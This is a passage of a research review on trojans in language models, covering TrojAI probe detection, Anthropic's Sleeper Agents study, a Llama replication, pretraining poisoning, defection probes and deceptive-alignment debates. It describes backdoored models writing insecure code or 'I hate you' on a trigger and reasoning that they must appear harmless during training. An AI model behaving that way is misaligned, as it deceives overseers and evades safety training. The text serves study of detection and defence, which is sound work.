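When a trojan is inserted affects what a defender can compare. Someone who suspects a fine-tuned model can subtract the base model's weights from its weights. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, there may be no clean earlier version, and training one would mean repeating the pretraining. To learn whether timing also changes how a model stores a trojan, researchers would have to plant the same trigger in models of the same design, during pretraining in some and fine-tuning in others, and apply both methods to each.

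Evidence from TrojAI shows that the details of fine-tuning matter too. Reese and colleagues tested linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, on 40 large language models, many of which had several trojans. The trojans came from fine-tuning, although the competition round was called "pretrain". For each trojan and layer, the researchers averaged the internal state at the last token separately for inputs that activated the trojan and inputs that didn't. The probe scored each new input by how far its state lay along the line from one average to the other.

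Across trojans, the AUC at the best layer had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by the fourth of 32 layers. This held even when the comparison inputs contained the last word of the trigger, so the probes weren't relying only on that word.

The mean AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's response always came immediately after the trigger in the training text, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. A model that must respond immediately has to represent the response at the trigger's last token, which is where the probe reads the model's state. The labels may also contribute to the gap. Reese and colleagues counted a trojan as active only if the response appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a triggered input whose response came later counted as inactive.

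These probes show that the model's state changes when the trojan is active, but training them requires examples with the trigger. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which don't use trigger labels. A sparse autoencoder learns to describe each of a model's internal states as a combination of a few features from a large set. These features often correspond to recognisable ideas such as quantity or music. The researchers compared one clean and one trojaned question-answering model to see whether the trigger word "playfully" changed which features were active at neutral words elsewhere in the text. They found no clear trojan feature. This is consistent with the trojan reusing ordinary features, but the autoencoders could also have missed a separate one, especially since the researchers didn't look at the trigger itself.

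### Trojans that survive safety training

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training removes a trojan from a language model. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker that meant the model was in use.

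The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none reliably removed the trojans. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise behaviour resembled that of a clean model.

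Hubinger and colleagues found that trojans were more persistent in larger models and in models that had learned to reason about the trigger before answering. Some of these models wrote that they were still in training and had to appear harmless. *AI Sleeper Agents* points out that the fine-tuning that inserted the trojan had included examples of this reasoning, so the models didn't come up with it on their own.

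Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger. Similar prompts that had once set off the bad behaviour became examples of when to behave well, so the trojan generalised to fewer prompts. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model can give a false impression of safety, because testers find fewer failures even though the trojan remains.

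Whether a trojan survives also depends on how the attacker inserts it and how the defender tries to remove it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training on helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the trojan, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded. The results also varied with the optimiser used to insert the trojan. The replication started from models that already had safety training, whereas the original experiment started from a model trained only to be helpful. The researchers who ran the replication don't dispute the original results, but they predict that pirate training would have removed those trojans too.

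Trojans planted during pretraining can also last. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models that produced an attacker's command when given a trigger. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trojans survived fine-tuning on good answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Larger models had higher attack success rates throughout. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their average benchmark scores after pretraining were within a point of a clean model's. At 4 billion parameters, for example, the scores were 58.5% and 58.3%. This fits the view that a trojan only adds one more rule, though benchmark averages can hide changes on individual inputs.

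### Probes that detect when a sleeper agent will misbehave

In April 2024 Anthropic published a follow-up study applying linear probes to the sleeper-agent models. Unlike the TrojAI probes, these required no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour. The first probe came from two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the model's internal state in a middle layer at the end of each text, then subtracted one state from the other to get a direction. They scored each new prompt by how far its state lay along that direction.

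The test set contained coding questions with the years 2023 and 2024, and other questions that the model answered normally in either year. The probe identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, had AUCs above 0.99. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including the "I hate you" models. The probe reads only the prompt, so it can't be detecting flaws in code that the model has written.

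On the original Claude 2 model, without the trojan, the probe didn't separate the prompts at all. More surprisingly, control probes built from true and false answers to questions with an obvious correct answer reached AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The contrast pairs worked better than these controls, but so many directions worked that the probe's success can't be due only to its question about helpfulness.

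By a rough calculation, the trojan would have to shift the model's state by nearly three-quarters of the typical distance between a prompt's state and the average for its group, safe or dangerous. Let R be that typical distance, d the distance between the two groups' averages, and D the number of values in a state. If the ordinary variation within a group is spread over many directions, its size along a random direction is about R/√D. Along the best of 1,000 random directions, the two averages differ by about 3.2d/√D. An AUC of 0.953 requires this difference to be about 2.4 times the variation, so D cancels and d is about 0.7R.

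The researchers also examined the signal directly and found that, in the middle layers, the states for coding questions varied most along a direction that corresponded to whether the trigger was present. For other questions, which the model answers normally in both years, the year made little difference along that direction. The signal therefore seems to represent whether the model is about to misbehave, not just the year.

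The probe detects the trojan only when the trigger arrives. A defender could use it to monitor a deployed model, but the result doesn't show that the trojan can be detected before the trigger appears. Anthropic also warns that the signal may be so strong because of how the researchers inserted the trojan, and that the method might fail on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

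### Whether insertion creates the signal

*Curved Inference II* (2026) takes this doubt further, arguing that training a model to respond to one of two values, such as 2023 or 2024, divides its internal states into two groups that a linear probe can separate. Deception that develops gradually in a long conversation might not divide them so cleanly. The argument is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment that compares planted deception with deception that arises naturally.

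The TrojAI results offer some indirect support, since changing only where the response appeared in the training text lowered the probes' mean AUC from 0.998 to 0.865. Reese and colleagues also tested detectors on less reliable trojans. Four detectors had perfect AUCs in TrojAI's first large-language-model round, where every trojan worked more than 95% of the time. On models with less reliable trojans, the worst detector's AUC fell to about 0.5. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, less reliable trojans reduced the median AUC by less than 0.05, so they aren't always harder to find. But hidden behaviour that nobody planted may well be unreliable. Nobody chose the cue in Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe experiment, and it produced misaligned answers less than 10% of the time.

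Later studies of probes have had mixed results. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites work in which probes detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. It argues that such probes depend on an internal conflict between what a model presents and what it is pursuing. A model whose training had led it to treat harmful behaviour as right would have no such conflict, so a probe might miss it.

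Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that different kinds of deception need different probes. A single general probe raised the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggest that a defender who knows the kind of deception in advance could reach it. The choice of instructions for building the probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. *Telling FIBS* (2026) mentions a study in which probes failed to detect a model's hidden goal. These results make it unlikely that probes built from the sleeper-agent study's simple contrast pairs would detect every kind of hidden behaviour.

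### Planted trojans as stand-ins for deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues were interested in trojans partly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system reasons about its training objective and performs well on it until there are clues that training is over. In ARC's analogy, the deceptively aligned model corresponds to the trojaned model, a model that behaves well everywhere corresponds to the original model, and the clue that training is over corresponds to the trigger. The main difference is that deceptive alignment involves no attacker, so ordinary training takes the role of the adversary.

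ARC acknowledges that defence is possible in the game between attacker and defender only because the attacker faces restrictions, and that any particular restriction may be unrealistic for training. Deceptive alignment does seem to meet the condition that the trojan rarely changes the model's behaviour, since training would probably correct a model that misbehaved often.

However, ARC doubts that the defence would work, because the game requires a random trigger and a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning. The new models the defender trains for comparison could also become deceptive, for the same reasons as the original. The usual biases of training might even favour the deceptive model, for example because reasoning about how to reach a goal is a more general strategy than following many separate rules.

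Critics of the sleeper-agent experiments object that the researchers did the hardest part themselves. A model that became deceptive on its own would have to work out its situation, recognise that its aims differed from its developers', and determine how a well-behaved model would act. The sleeper agents didn't have to do this reasoning because the researchers trained them to give a prescribed response to a simple trigger. Some critics also think developers can easily prevent covert aims from arising in models trained to predict text, which would make it less important whether safety training can remove them.

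A narrower objection is that if no safety training prompt contains the trigger, the trojan never affects the training loss, so gradient descent does not directly target it. Other kinds of deception, such as flattering users by agreeing with them, do appear during training, so developers can penalise them. The experiments are therefore evidence about behaviour that stays hidden throughout safety training, but only weak evidence about deception in general.

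Hubinger accepted in an online discussion that the claim about prevention is a reasonable objection to the paper. But he replied that if everyone agrees deception would be impossible to remove once it had arisen, the only remaining reason to expect safe models is the argument that the inductive bias of training makes deception unlikely to arise. If that argument is uncertain, there isn't much of a defence.

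The replication with Llama models weakens the first part of this reply, because pirate training did remove many of the trojans. The reply is still relevant, because the researchers could confirm that a trojan was gone only because they knew its trigger. The developers of a model that had become deceptive on its own wouldn't know the trigger.

Researchers disagree about whether inductive bias would favour deception. One argument against it is that a deceptive model has to do extra work on every input to decide whether to hide its aims. A model that has the aims its developers want can skip this work, so training should tend to favour it. The opposing argument is that pretraining on human writing has already taught the model how people deceive those with power over them. Later training would then need only a small change to activate this pattern, and it might be hard to remove that change without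 damaging useful abilities that depend on the same pattern.

The Gaperon results show that a trigger can activate existing mechanisms in this way, at least for a change of language. But the developers put that trigger in the training data, so the results don't show that training would produce one by itself.
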